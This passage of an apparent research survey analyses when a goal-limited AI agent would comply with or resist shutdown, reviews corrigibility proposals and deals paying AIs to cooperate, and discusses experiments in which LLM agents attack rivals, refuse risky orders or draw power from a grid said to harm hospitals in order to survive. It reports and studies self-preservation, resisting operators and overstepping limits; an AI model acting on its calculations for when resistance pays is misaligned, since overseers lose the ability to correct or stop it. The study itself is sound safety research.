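The best reply is that the states in Dreamland are too alike to have independent rewards. If all 81 shared a single random reward, the maximiser would enter Dreamland only 10% of the time, as often as it chose shutdown. But by the same reasoning, if the agent didn't care about the differences between the nine other end states, they would also share a reward, and it would choose shutdown half the time. We therefore have to count only the differences that matter to the agent, which requires knowing something about its goals. A satiable agent may care about very few differences between end states.

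Thorstad's most fundamental objection is that rearranging an agent's rewards gives us information about other possible agents, not about this one. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. It isn't a matter of luck that they don't have the opposite values. Adding blackmail and murder as options creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, but it hardly makes this person more likely to commit a crime.

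Krakovna and Kramar's theorem is the best answer to this objection, because it rearranges only the rewards that training did not determine. It shows that good behaviour in training can't by itself rule out an agent that avoids shutdown, but not that such agents are common, because it assumes that every goal that fits the training is equally likely. It also assumes that the agent can't return from the new situation to any state it visited in training. Krakovna and Kramar list both as simplifying assumptions for later work to relax.

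Suppose there is a 90% chance that an agent learned in training to accept shutdown and will do so in new situations, and a 10% chance that its goal there is effectively random. If there are nine end states besides shutdown, the agent has a 9% chance of avoiding shutdown, compared with 90% if its goal were certain to be random. Having a million other end states would raise the 9% only to about 10%. In this example, how well training carries over matters far more than the number of options, and we can't learn that from the theorem.

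Training might also strengthen a system's tendency to seek power. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a system that seeks power but behaves well in training because it expects its supervisors to penalise anything else. Its good behaviour earns high rewards, which reinforce the goals behind it. This is a reason not to trust good behaviour in training too much, though the argument applies only to a system that already has such goals and can predict what its supervisors will penalise.

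Even a 9% chance could be serious in a very capable system. Tarsney argues that if agents do seek power by default, and alignment is difficult, we shouldn't be extremely confident before deployment that training has removed the tendency. But Tarsney is unsure whether alignment will be that difficult, and criticises the theorems for assuming too much. They require particular kinds of environment, and agents that maximise, or have been trained to maximise, a discounted sum of rewards. Tarsney's alternative allows any goal that ranks final outcomes, in any finite series of choices and chance events. It still assumes that agents maximise expected utility, so it doesn't cover satisficers.

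Tarsney finds that power is more useful for predicting behaviour when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. An agent with that much control could bring about almost any outcome, so almost any goal would favour having it. We often can't rank smaller gains, such as an addition to a satiable agent's modest reserve, without knowing what the agent wants.

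## The satisfied agent with an off switch

In the power-seeking theorems, an agent shuts down only if it chooses to, but in practice somebody else usually controls the off switch. An agent that is content with what it has can lose all of it when that person presses the switch, so it must either accept that risk or try to prevent it.

### Comply or resist

Suppose an agent can comply with its operators or resist them. If it complies, it keeps running with probability *s*. If it resists, it wins and keeps running with probability *w*, and otherwise the operators shut it down.

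Let running be worth 1 and shutdown 0. If a satiable agent already has everything it wants, winning only lets it keep running, so a win is also worth 1. An insatiable agent could use its freedom to gather far more, so suppose a win is worth 1,000 to it. The table shows the average value of each choice when *w* is 0.6.

| *s* | Complying | Resisting, satiable agent | Resisting, insatiable agent |
|---|---|---|---|
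| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.6 | 600 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 600 |

When complying is 99% safe, the satiable agent complies, but the insatiable agent resists and would do so even with a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning. When complying is only 50% safe, both resist. Satisfaction removes the motive to gamble for more, but the satiable agent still prefers whichever option is more likely to keep it running.

The agent also has to be satisfied with what it gets under its operators' control. If complying gives it only 60% of what it could use, complying is worth 0.594 even when it is 99% safe, and resisting becomes slightly better.

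So far, resisting has had no cost. Suppose now that it costs *k*, whether or not it succeeds, and that being shut down is worth *v*. This value is above 0 if some of what the agent wants carries on without it. A broom that has to keep a cauldron full, for example, loses little by stopping if the cauldron is already full and unlikely to leak. Complying is then worth *s* + (1 − *s*)*v*, and resisting is worth *w* + (1 − *w*)*v* − *k*. Subtracting one from the other shows that the satiable agent resists only if

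(*w* − *s*)(1 − *v*) > *k*.

*w* − *s* is how much resisting improves the agent's chance of running, and 1 − *v* is how much it loses by stopping. Suppose *w* is 0.6, *s* is 0.5 and *k* is 0.05. If *v* is 0, the left side is 0.1 and the agent resists. If *v* is 0.6, the left side is 0.04 and the agent complies. The threshold is a *v* of 0.5. If complying gives the agent at least as good a chance of running as resisting does, it has no reason to resist at any *v* between 0 and 1, even if *k* is 0.

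### The case for cooperation

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, applied this kind of reasoning to Omohundro's prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. He argued that these tendencies are less threatening in a system that might defeat people but isn't certain to, because a lower chance of winning weakens the motive to fight. Developers could weaken that motive further by building systems that are easily satisfied, and by making credible commitments that narrow the gap between what a system gets by cooperating and what it gets by winning.

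Shulman claimed in *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique* that almost all goals make an agent risk-averse about resources. Salamon gave an example in *Risk-averse preferences as an AI safety technique*, a talk on their joint work. An AI wants copies of a particular genome, up to some maximum number, and can have either a trillionth of the universe for certain or a 10% chance of all of it. If a trillionth of the universe has room for the maximum, the AI takes the certain offer. If the maximum would fill the universe, the gamble yields 100 billion times as many copies on average.

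Salamon argued that an AI with an even higher maximum might be fairly cautious. Such an AI could reach its maximum only if the universe has strange physics that gives access to vastly more resources. Even at odds of 1 in 10²⁰, this possibility could matter more to it than all the ordinary resources in the universe. It would then want resources mainly for physics experiments, and controlling twice as much of the universe wouldn't double its chance of discovering such physics. This part of the argument is speculative, and it shows only that the AI would value extra resources less and less, not that it would ever have enough.

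Forethought has since worked out what such cooperation might cost. Its example AI values wealth of *x* dollars at 1 − *e*^(−0.01*x*). This value approaches 1 but never reaches it, and $394 provides 98% of that maximum, so a few hundred dollars nearly satiates the AI. If the AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, gets nothing if it fails, and believes there is a 51% chance that people will pay what they promise, an offer of $394 is enough to make it cooperate. If it discounts future payments at 10% a year, that offer is equivalent to about 10 cents a day.

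The table extends the calculation to other levels of trust and compares three AIs. The coefficient in the exponent, 0.01 in the example, measures risk aversion. A risk-neutral AI values every unit of resources equally.

| Chance that people pay | Offer needed, coefficient 0.01 | Offer needed, coefficient 0.000001 | Offer needed, risk-neutral AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | $71 | $710,000 | 51% of the universe |
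| 75% | $110 | $1.1 million | 67% of the universe |
| 51% | $394 | $3.94 million | 98% of the universe |
| 50% or less | no offer is enough | no offer is enough | all of the universe or more |

The last row repeats the condition *w* − *s*, with *s* as the chance of payment. A nearly satiable AI is inexpensive to pay, but no payment can make up for a lack of trust. Salamon pointed out that smaller promises, which people can keep quickly, are easier to trust.

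An AI can also be too easily satisfied. Forethought describes an AI that would cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 rather than try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. If its risk-aversion coefficient were more than about seven times as high, it would steal, because $10 would already give it over half of all it could want. Developers who aim for very modest wants in order to make rebellion less attractive may therefore make small thefts more attractive.

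Another worry is that an AI that makes the same choice many times, or runs as many copies, might reason that its gambles will average out. Forethought answers that an agent with the utility function it recommends makes the same choice about a given gamble at every level of wealth. If such an agent rejects each of a set of independent bets, it also rejects the whole set.

Whether developers can train such preferences is an open question. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), training models on a description of the desired character made them risk-averse in situations unlike those used in training. The models were fairly small, with 9 to 31 billion parameters, and the paper leaves open whether their preferences were coherent enough for developers to buy their cooperation. Developers can't safely offer a model a real chance of taking over, so they would have to hope that a model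 trained to be cautious about small sums would also be cautious about a takeover. Forethought mentions early experiments in which caution carried over substantially but imperfectly to gambles with astronomical stakes.

### Wants that nobody can satisfy

An AI may also have preferences that people cannot satisfy. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that one insatiable preference is enough to make the whole set insatiable. For example, people want only so much oxygen, but most would take an easy opportunity to become far richer or make the world much better.

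This is correct, but an insatiable AI can still have good reason to comply. If complying is 99% safe and resisting works 60% of the time, resisting is the better choice only if winning is worth more than 1.65 times as much as complying. An AI should therefore comply if fulfilling its unmet wishes would add only 30% to the value it already gets. The case for resisting is much stronger if the AI values some resource in direct proportion to its amount. Even if that preference has a weight of one in a million, it will determine the AI's choice when victory would multiply the resource a billionfold.

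Redwood Research adds that satisfying an AI's modest preferences can give its ambitious ones more influence over what it does. If 90% of an AI's motivation is easy to satisfy and 10% is ambitious and harmful, satisfying the 90% leaves the other 10% to direct most of its behaviour. Redwood compares this to a government that feeds citizens who fundamentally oppose it, which gives them more time to organise a rebellion. The AI would still have more to lose than one with only ambitious goals, since getting caught would end the arrangement.

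### When a threat reverses the argument

Shulman's argument depends on compliance being safer than resistance, and a credible threat of shutdown can change that if complying doesn't protect the agent. When operators shut down only agents that resist, the threat leaves *s* high and makes resistance less attractive. But if they have decided to replace an agent next month whatever it does, *s* is close to zero.

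If *s* is 0.02, *k* is 0.05 and shutdown is worth nothing to the agent, it should resist if its chance of winning is above 7%. Its satisfaction no longer restrains it, because shutdown would take away what satisfied it. Limited liability also weakens any further threat, since the operators can't take much from an agent that already expects to lose everything.

Operators may want to stop a well-behaved agent because a better one is available, or because they suspect a fault that it doesn't know about. The more often they do this, the stronger the agent's case for resistance becomes, but if they promise never to do it, they give up much of the purpose of the switch. They can avoid some of this difficulty by raising *v* instead of *s*, for example by letting others continue the agent's project.

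Outsiders can make threats too. Suppose somebody threatens to destroy an agent unless it helps them, and would carry out the threat 30% of the time if it refused and 5% of the time if it helped. If the operators catch and shut down half of the agents that help, refusing gives the agent a 70% chance of surviving and helping gives it 47.5%, so it refuses. If they catch only a fifth, helping gives it a 76% chance, so it helps. A satiable agent may therefore obey whoever has more control over its survival, even though it isn't drawn to whoever offers it most. When outsiders offer payment instead, Forethought expects developers to have the advantage, because developers can build a record of keeping their promises and an outsider's offer might be a test.

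Cooperation also becomes less attractive as an agent grows more powerful. Redwood estimates that a satisfied AI will stay under control as long as its chance of taking over is below the share of its wants that developers satisfy, multiplied by the chance that they will keep satisfying them. If developers satisfy 99% of its wants and it is 90% sure that they will continue, the limit is about 89%. A superintelligence could put its chance of taking over above that. Both Redwood and Forethought therefore recommend such arrangements for a limited period, in which AIs that aren't yet confident of taking over could help people prepare for AIs that are.

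### A small risk every year

A 99% chance of surviving is reassuring if the agent faces the risk only once. If it faces the risk every year, it will probably last about a century. Suppose a satiable agent gains 1 in every year that it runs, and a single successful act of resistance would make it safe forever. Complying is then worth *s*/(1 − *ds*), where *d* is the discount factor per year, and victory is worth 1/(1 − *d*). With no other costs and no value in being shut down, the agent should resist if

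*w* > *s*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *ds*).

The table shows how good its chance of winning has to be.

| Yearly risk of shutdown if it complies | *d* = 0.9 | *d* = 0.99 | *d* = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 91% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 91% |

At a yearly risk of 1%, a patient agent with a discount factor of 0.999 should resist even if it has only a 9% chance of winning, although it never wants more than 1 unit a year. Complying is worth about 90 to it, and permanent safety is worth 1,000. If victory still left a yearly risk of 0.1%, the agent would need an 18% chance of winning. The agent in the first example complied when *s* was 0.99 because *s* covered its whole future rather than a single year.

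Salamon suggested that an AI that cared only about the next moment wouldn't plan an escape that took longer. In the formula, a discount factor of 0 raises the required chance of winning to *s*. According to Salamon, the difficulty is building in a measure of time that the AI couldn't tamper with.

The result also depends on whether the agent wants a fixed amount per year or a fixed amount in total. Suppose it wants 10 units over its lifetime, collects 1 a year, and has no use for any smaller total. At a yearly risk of 1%, it has a 90% chance of collecting all 10, so however patient it is, it should resist only if its chance of winning is above 90%. Once it has 10 units that nobody can take back, it has no further reason to resist.

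Forethought's example AI is closer to this type because its satisfaction depends on total wealth. If people paid it $10 a day, it would have $400 after 40 days. At a yearly risk of 1%, its chance of being stopped before then would be about 0.1%. A steady wage can therefore satisfy an agent that wants a certain total long before the risk of shutdown becomes large, but not an agent that wants to receive the wage forever.

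### Interruptions and reserves

After an interruption, the agent still has part of its future. If it resumes after *n* periods with probability *r*, being stopped is worth *r* × *d*ⁿ times as much as running, and we can use this fraction as *v*. Suppose again that *w* is 0.6, *s* is 0.5 and *k* is 0.05, so the agent complies if *v* is at least 0.5. The table shows roughly the longest interruption it would accept.

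| Discount factor | Certain to resume | 80% chance of resuming |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 periods | 4 periods |
| 0.99 | 69 periods | 47 periods |
| 0.999 | 693 periods | 470 periods |

A patient agent therefore loses more from a shutdown but less from an interruption. If its chance of resuming is below 50%, it should resist even the shortest interruption. An operator thus gains little by telling an agent that a stop is temporary unless the agent believes it.

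Storing a program can make a shutdown more like an interruption. Redwood Research gives the example of an AI that wants its developers to permanently keep its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Keeping them raises *v* if the AI expects somebody to run it again or values the storage itself, but it doesn't help an agent that has to finish a job tonight.

The agent may also be able to raise *v* by preparing for the interruption. A machine that has to supply paperclips every week could build up a stock for customers to draw on while it is off. Suppose each unit of stock halves the agent's loss from stopping and takes 0.02 to produce and store. The other figures are unchanged.

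| Units in stock | Value of complying | Value of resisting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.835 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.889 | 0.845 |
| 5 | 0.884 | 0.838 |

The agent resists interruption when it has no stock. Its best plan is to store four units, stop there, and comply when the operators want to interrupt it, so the precaution makes it easier to switch off.

This works only because the stock keeps the agent's goal met while the agent is off. A stock of paperclips would not help an agent that wanted to keep running for its own sake. If such an agent could stop because it ran out of money for electricity, saving money would raise *s*. If the danger is that a person might switch it off, a reserve can't raise *s* directly, though it might raise *w*.

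A satiable agent has little reason to build up a reserve to raise *w*, its chance of winning, while its operators treat it well. If *s* is 0.99, raising *w* from 60% to 90% gains it nothing, because it would still comply. An insatiable agent would benefit from every increase. The reserve could also harm the satiable agent, since operators who notice it may become suspicious and more likely to use the switch. Both reasons are weaker if the agent expects its operators to change their minds, because a reserve that is useless today could become valuable.

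### Making shutdown no loss

Designers could try to build an agent that doesn't mind being shut down, instead of making compliance safer. Thornley defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. An agent that accepts shutdown because it wants nothing would be easy to build but useless.

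*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) considers a robot that wants what a person wants but is unsure what that is. Suppose the robot believes an action has an 80% chance of being worth 1 to the person and a 20% chance of being worth −1, while switching off is worth 0. If it acts at once, the average result is 0.6. If it first gives the person a chance to switch it off, and the person always knows whether the action is good, the average is 0.8, so the robot does better by not disabling the switch.

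This changes the factor 1 − *v*. Running is no longer worth a fixed 1, because a person pressing the switch is evidence that continuing would do harm. After a press, the robot expects running to be worth less than stopping, so preventing the press would be a mistake by its own standards.

The argument depends on how much the robot trusts the person. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, waiting is worth 0.8 − *e*, so the robot should wait only if *e* is below 20%. A robot that was 99% sure its action was good should wait only if the person was wrong less than 1% of the time. As the robot learns more about what people want, it may have less reason to defer to them. The argument also gives a machine that simply wants a million paperclips no reason to defer, because it learns nothing about the value of paperclips when someone presses the switch.

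**Utility indifference.** Soares and colleagues (2015) examined a proposal that would work even for such a machine in *Corrigibility*. Whenever somebody pressed the button, a correction built in by the designers would raise the machine's utility by the amount it expected to lose. This sets *v* to 1 in the inequality, so the left side becomes zero and any cost of resisting is enough to keep the agent from doing it.

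A correction that is too large or too small can give the agent a reason to resist. Suppose *s* is 0.99, *w* is 0.6 and *k* is 0.05, and the designers mistakenly set *v*, the value of shutdown, to 1.2. Then *w* − *s* and 1 − *v* are both negative, and their product is 0.078, which is more than *k*. The agent should resist because resisting raises its chance of being shut down from 1% to 40%, and shutdown is worth more to it than running. If *s* is only 0.2 and the designers set *v* to 0.8, the product is 0.08 and the agent resists in order to keep running. Small errors are harmless here because resisting carries a penalty, *k*, but if *k* were zero, only an exact correction would work.

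The main objection applies even when the correction is exact. An indifferent agent has no reason to stop anyone from pressing the button, but it also has no reason to keep the button working. If maintaining the button took even a thousandth of the agent's output, the agent would do better to let it break. It would also have no reason to give a button to any new system it built. Soares and colleagues concluded that none of the proposals they considered had been shown to meet all of their requirements.

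*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) is about agents that learn from experience. Its example is a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or carry boxes in from outside. Carrying is more important and earns a larger reward, but when it rains, a person stops the robot and brings it indoors. The robot may learn from this to stay inside even when the weather is fine.

Suppose a robot earns 2 for sorting and 3 for an uninterrupted trip outside, but half of all trips are interrupted and earn nothing. If the robot learns from what follows each action on average, it will value a trip at 1.5 and stay inside. Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, values each action by the best that could follow it. Interruptions don't lower this estimate, so a robot using Q-learning still values a trip at 3. Orseau and Armstrong showed that Q-learning is safely interruptible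 in this sense and that Sarsa, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes, can be made so with a small change.

The agent learns to choose as if interruptions never happened. In the inequality, it treats both *s* and *w* as 1, so the difference between them disappears. The guarantee requires the agent to resume often enough to keep learning its task, so it doesn't cover permanent shutdown. It also covers only what the agent learns from being interrupted, not what a more capable agent might do if it worked out from its general knowledge that people could switch it off.

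**No preference between lives of different lengths.** Elliott Thornley, who also co-wrote Forethought's report, proposes agents that prefer one life to another only if both last equally long. Such an agent might prefer a ten-year life in which it makes more paperclips to one in which it makes fewer, but it would have no preference between any ten-year life and any twenty-year one.

Lacking a preference is different from valuing two options equally. Thornley illustrates this with ice cream. Someone might pick at random between pistachio and mint, and still pick at random after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they would always choose mint with chips over plain mint. If they had valued pistachio and plain mint exactly equally, they would now choose the mint with chips. The agent's lack of preference has to persist after any improvement, however large, so designers don't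 need to calculate an exact correction as they do for utility indifference.

Under some further conditions, such an agent acts as if it were certain that it couldn't change how long it will run. Suppose it will run for either one year or two, and each year is worth 1. If it complies, the two lengths are equally likely. Resisting raises the chance of two years to 60% but lowers the total value by 0.05, however long the agent runs. An ordinary agent compares the averages, 1.5 for complying and 1.55 for resisting, and resists. Thornley's agent compares runs of the same length. Resisting lowers the value of a one-year run from 1 to 0.95 and a two-year run from 2 to 1.95, so the agent complies.

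The proposal removes *w* − *s* from the decision and leaves only *k*. Thornley and his co-authors have trained simple agents to choose at random between lives of different lengths by rewarding them less for repeatedly choosing the same length. Much more capable agents may not learn to do this. A neutral agent could also create a new agent that resists shutdown. Thornley replies that the easiest agent to create is a copy, which would be neutral too, and that a neutral agent wouldn't give up anything to hide its attempts to create a different kind of agent.

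Obstacles other than shutdown pose a harder problem. Suppose the operators leave the agent running but take away half of its tools, so that it achieves only half as much. This makes its life worse whether it lasts one year or two, so the agent has a reason to prevent the loss. Sensitivity to such obstacles is also useful, because an agent that expects a penalty for stealing has a reason to work instead. Thornley argues that operators who saw an agent obstructing them would probably shut it down rather than fight it, and the agent wouldn't resist being shut down.

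That reply is convincing when operators notice the obstruction and are willing to stop the agent completely. It is less convincing when they depend on the agent's work and would rather restrict the agent than shut it down. A modest aspiration would help in this case, because an agent that can fully meet its aspiration with half of its tools loses nothing when operators remove the other half.

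## Language models in simulations of scarcity

We can calculate what the machines in the earlier examples should do because we know their goals exactly. Nobody can do this for a language model, which learns its behaviour from an enormous amount of text. In 2025 several research groups instead ran experiments to see how models behave, mostly by having them control simulated agents that stop permanently when they run out of energy.

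### Agents that run on energy

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) adapts Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which agents compete for food on a grid. In this version, a language model chooses each agent's actions. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, and gains 50 when it reaches food. It can share its energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. It dies when its energy runs out. The prompt gives the agent these rules but no goal.

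When food was plentiful, most agents kept small reserves. In a test with GPT-4o mini, most reproduced soon after they had enough energy to do so. An agent that reproduces at 155 units of energy has 5 left, enough to stand still for five steps. Few agents died, because they could quickly find more food. A sizeable minority built up much more energy before reproducing.

In another test, Masumori and Ikegami allowed reproduction only while there were fewer than 60 agents. Once the agents had reached this limit and had plenty of energy, GPT-4.1 mini's mostly stopped moving, while GPT-4o's kept exploring. We would expect a satiable agent to stop moving when it had no further use for energy.

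In a harsher test, two agents started side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. An agent that stays still lasts about 20 steps. If it kills the other immediately, it lasts about 40 before starving. The agents can see only nearby cells, so they don't know that there is no food. Masumori and Ikegami ran this test with eight models, then repeated it after adding one sentence to the prompt: "You are a player in a simulation game."

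In another experiment, a single agent received an order in its prompt to collect treasure in the north within 20 steps. In one version, the route was safe. In the other, the agent had to cross a poison zone, and the prompt included a warning that stepping on it meant the agent would "die soon".

### What six trials can show

Masumori and Ikegami report percentages without giving the number of trials, but every percentage in these tests is a multiple of one sixth, and the reported spreads also fit six trials. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 shared energy 0.333 times per trial on average, with a standard deviation of 0.816. An agent that shared twice in one trial and never in the other five would produce exactly these figures. The table therefore converts the percentages into trials out of six.

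| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared energy | Obeyed the order to cross poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83.3% to 16.7%, or from five of six trials to one. If the extra sentence had no effect, a difference this large in either direction would occur about 8% of the time. The zeros are also uncertain, because a model that attacks in a third of trials has about a 9% chance of making no attacks in six. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the paper's text contradicts its table by describing the attacks as disappearing without the game sentence.

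The evidence that poison made agents less obedient is stronger. Across all eight models, agents obeyed in 45 of 48 trials when the route was safe and in 31 of 48 when it was poisoned. That drop is too large to dismiss as chance, though it doesn't apply to every model. GPT-4o mini obeyed in only three of six trials on the safe route, so we can learn very little from its obeying in two of six on the poisoned one.

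These results are evidence against a single survival instinct, which we would expect to make the same models attack and avoid poison. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials but always walked into the poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in five of six trials but usually refused to cross the poison. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, although Masumori and Ikegami write that larger models are more aggressive.

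Refusing to cross the poison may also have been sensible for an agent that cared only about the treasure, because setting out would gain its operators nothing if it expected to die on the way. The three models that always obeyed advanced 6.7 cells on average, compared with 12.7 to 14 on the safe route to the same place. This suggests that the poison killed them about halfway, although the paper counts these trials as successes.

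### Taking electricity from a hospital

Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, tested what agents would do to people to survive. Each simulation contains four copies of the same model, whose goal is to survive for 13 turns. Every agent uses 1 unit of power per turn. It can draw up to 5 units at a time from a shared battery, accept power from another agent, or take 10 units from a forbidden grid. According to the prompt, the grid supplies hospitals and homes, and using it "directly harms humans". Each use counts as one act of harm.

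Under scarcity, each agent starts with slightly less power than it needs to survive, and all four can survive if each takes 2.5 units from the battery. In the medium- and high-resource conditions, every agent starts with enough to survive without taking anything. Mohammadi and Yavari ran 570 simulations, including tests of ways to reduce the harm. The reported spreads and significance levels are consistent with ten runs for each combination of model and condition, which is a somewhat firmer basis than six trials.

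The models differed widely in how often they used the grid. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never used it in any condition. Qwen 2.5 72B used it 31.3 times per run under scarcity and 19.7 times when resources were high. For a distilled version of DeepSeek R1, the figures were 21.0 and 18.0. Five of the 11 models changed their behaviour significantly with the amount of power available.

Scarcity therefore made some models behave worse, but it can't explain most of what they did. When Qwen's agents had no need to use the grid, they still used it 63% as often as they did under scarcity. Even under scarcity, one use per agent would have supplied four times the missing power. Qwen's agents took about 313 units between them, in a game where four agents can use at most 52.

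Agents in this game face very little bad luck that a reserve could protect them from, because power runs down at a fixed rate and no agent can take another's store. An agent with enough power for the remaining turns is certain to survive, so it has no reason to gather more unless it has misunderstood the rules or expects the game to continue.

Models that avoided the grid kept only about half of their agents alive, although equal shares of the battery would have saved them all. Neither these models nor the others often shared power. Some models took far more than they needed and others failed to secure the little they needed, so neither group managed a safety margin well.

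Mohammadi and Yavari also tried to reduce the harm in two of the worst models. One method put moral guidance in the prompt from the start. Another added messages during the game, such as one stating that the agent felt guilty after it had used the grid. A third also stored these messages as memories. The table shows the average number of forbidden uses per run. The first two figures for Gemini are estimates from its published rates.

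| Method | Qwen 2.5 72B, scarce | Qwen 2.5 72B, high | Gemini 2.0 Flash, scarce | Gemini 2.0 Flash, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 19.7 | about 36 | about 24 |
| Guidance from the start | 20.8 | 1.8 | 8.5 | 2.7 |
| Messages during the game | 6.9 | 3.6 | 8.2 | 4.8 |
| Messages and memories | 3.9 | 0.9 | 5.7 | 3.9 |

Mohammadi and Yavari argue that their messages work far better than guidance alone. That is true of Qwen under scarcity, but when resources were high, both models used the grid less if they had guidance from the start than if they had messages and no memories. More important for the question of safety margins, the agents hardly needed the extra power. Every Qwen agent survived scarcity when they averaged 6.9 forbidden uses per run, and 97.5% survived when they averaged 3.9.

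### When the goal is to have the right amount

The agents need only a limited amount of power to survive for 13 turns, but they have to work out how much. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave models goals that were limited by design. In their simplest task of this kind, the model has to keep a quantity close to a set point, as an animal does with its body temperature. At each step it learns the current level and its reward, then chooses how much to consume. The supply is unlimited, and random changes push the level up or down. The model loses reward if the level moves too far from the set point in either direction.

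One study tested GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku in ten trials of 100 steps. With one quantity to control, both models mostly succeeded with few mistakes, and they could wait without consuming anything when the level was too high. With two independent quantities, both models sometimes controlled them well for a while and then let one climb far above its set point.

Another task had no set point, but each further unit of a good brought a smaller reward. The model could collect ten units per step, and the best policy was to divide them between two goods. Models often collected only one of the goods instead. The table gives examples from both tasks.

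| Task | Model | Start of the drift | Result after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two set points of 100 | GPT-4o mini | Step 42 | One level 227 above its set point |
| Two set points of 100 | GPT-4o mini | Step 8 | One level 10,978 above its set point |
| Two goods | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Step 4 | 1,076 of one good, 154 of the other |
| Two goods, with a hint to balance them | GPT-4o mini | Step 2 | 1,105 of one good, 125 of the other |

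Pihlakas and Kuriakose picked these trials to illustrate the failures and don't report how often each kind of failure occurred. Some trials went well to the end. Their results show that models can drift into unlimited accumulation, but not how likely this is.

Models also didn't always take too much. In a task about a crop of potatoes that grew back faster when more remained, GPT-4o mini let the crop reach its maximum and then harvested less than it could have. Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too much and slowed the regrowth, though it didn't wipe out the crop.

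The agent in the set-point task doesn't need a surplus as a reserve against bad luck, because no run ends early, whatever the level. The model can also correct a shortage by consuming more at the next step, but it can't remove a surplus and has to wait for random changes to bring the level down. A cautious agent that had to err would therefore stay slightly below the set point. Even an agent that wrongly feared a shortage would have no use for a surplus of 10,978, because the largest random changes in the published examples are 7 units.

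The way the surplus grew points to a different cause. In the most extreme trial, GPT-4o mini consumed 15 units, then 20, 25, 30 and 35, and near the end it reached 325. This pattern would be expected of an agent continuing the number sequence in its own earlier answers, whereas an agent responding to its level would have stopped. Pihlakas and Kuriakose call such behaviour self-imitation drift. A later abstract of *BioBlue* proposes it as the main hypothesis, but leaves open why the failures appear only when a model has several objectives.

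Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta also consider other explanations in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*. Models may fall back on maximising when uncertain, because much of their training rewards higher scores without limit. Training that adds the scores for different objectives together may also teach models that doing very well on one makes up for neglecting another. The paper reports that models usually don't recover once they start to drift.

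To distinguish self-imitation from a general habit of maximising, researchers could hide the model's earlier answers and show it only its current levels, since the set-point task doesn't require memory. If the drift disappeared, self-imitation would be the likely cause. If the model still consumed more while far above the set point, a general habit of maximising would be more likely.

### Simulations from 2026

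All of these results come from models released in 2024 and 2025, and newer models may behave differently. Researchers built more simulations of scarcity in 2026, but with different rules, so the three below don't repeat the earlier tests. Papers from 2026 don't all use newer models either. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, makes the decisions for agents that die when they run out of food.

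*TerraLingua* (2026) gives each agent a fixed lifespan and a store of energy, and tells it how much of each remains. One published log describes two agents that repeatedly steal energy from each other, until one gives up and the other keeps watch for further attacks. A single log is not enough to tell how common such fights are. The design could be useful for studying satiation, because energy that an agent can't use before its lifespan ends adds nothing to its safety, so a cautious agent should gather less as it gets older.

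In *The Energy Society* (2026), the computation behind every word an agent generates uses up some of its budget, and the agent stops operating when the budget is gone. Long deliberation about how to survive can therefore bring it closer to ruin. Running out actually stops the agent and isn't just described in the prompt. However, the language model behind the agent remains available for the next run, so the paper uses "survival" only as an analogy.

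### Rival explanations

Masumori and Ikegami think that language models learn survival habits from human writing. People often write about what someone does when food runs out, so a model trained to predict text could learn to continue such stories. This would explain why agents fight for energy without being given a goal. As further evidence, they note that the energy levels at which agents reproduced follow Taylor's law, a pattern common in animal populations. But here the pattern means little more than that energy levels varied more for agents with higher averages, which could happen for many reasons.

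They checked whether the word "kill" was responsible by replacing "attack and kill" with milder wording, and saw similar behaviour. But the rest of the prompt still sounded like a story about living things, with agents that could die, details of each one's age, parent and descendants, and a request for its "thoughts and feelings". A stricter test would keep all the numbers but describe energy as a counter and death as the end of a session. Models should then attack less if they were imitating stories about survival, and just as often if they were reasoning from the rules.

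A model may also be playing whatever role the prompt suggests. GPT-4o attacked less when it was told it was in a game, which Masumori and Ikegami interpret as a sign that its aggression may reflect a genuine survival instinct. The result fits role-play at least as well. Telling the model it was in a game changed neither the rules nor the energy available, so it could have affected only how the model understood its situation. But a frightened person would also calm down on learning that the danger was imaginary, so the result is consistent with both explanations. Researchers could instead ask the model to play a miser in some trials and a monk in others, while varying how much energy it has. If the model is role-playing, the character should matter more than the energy.

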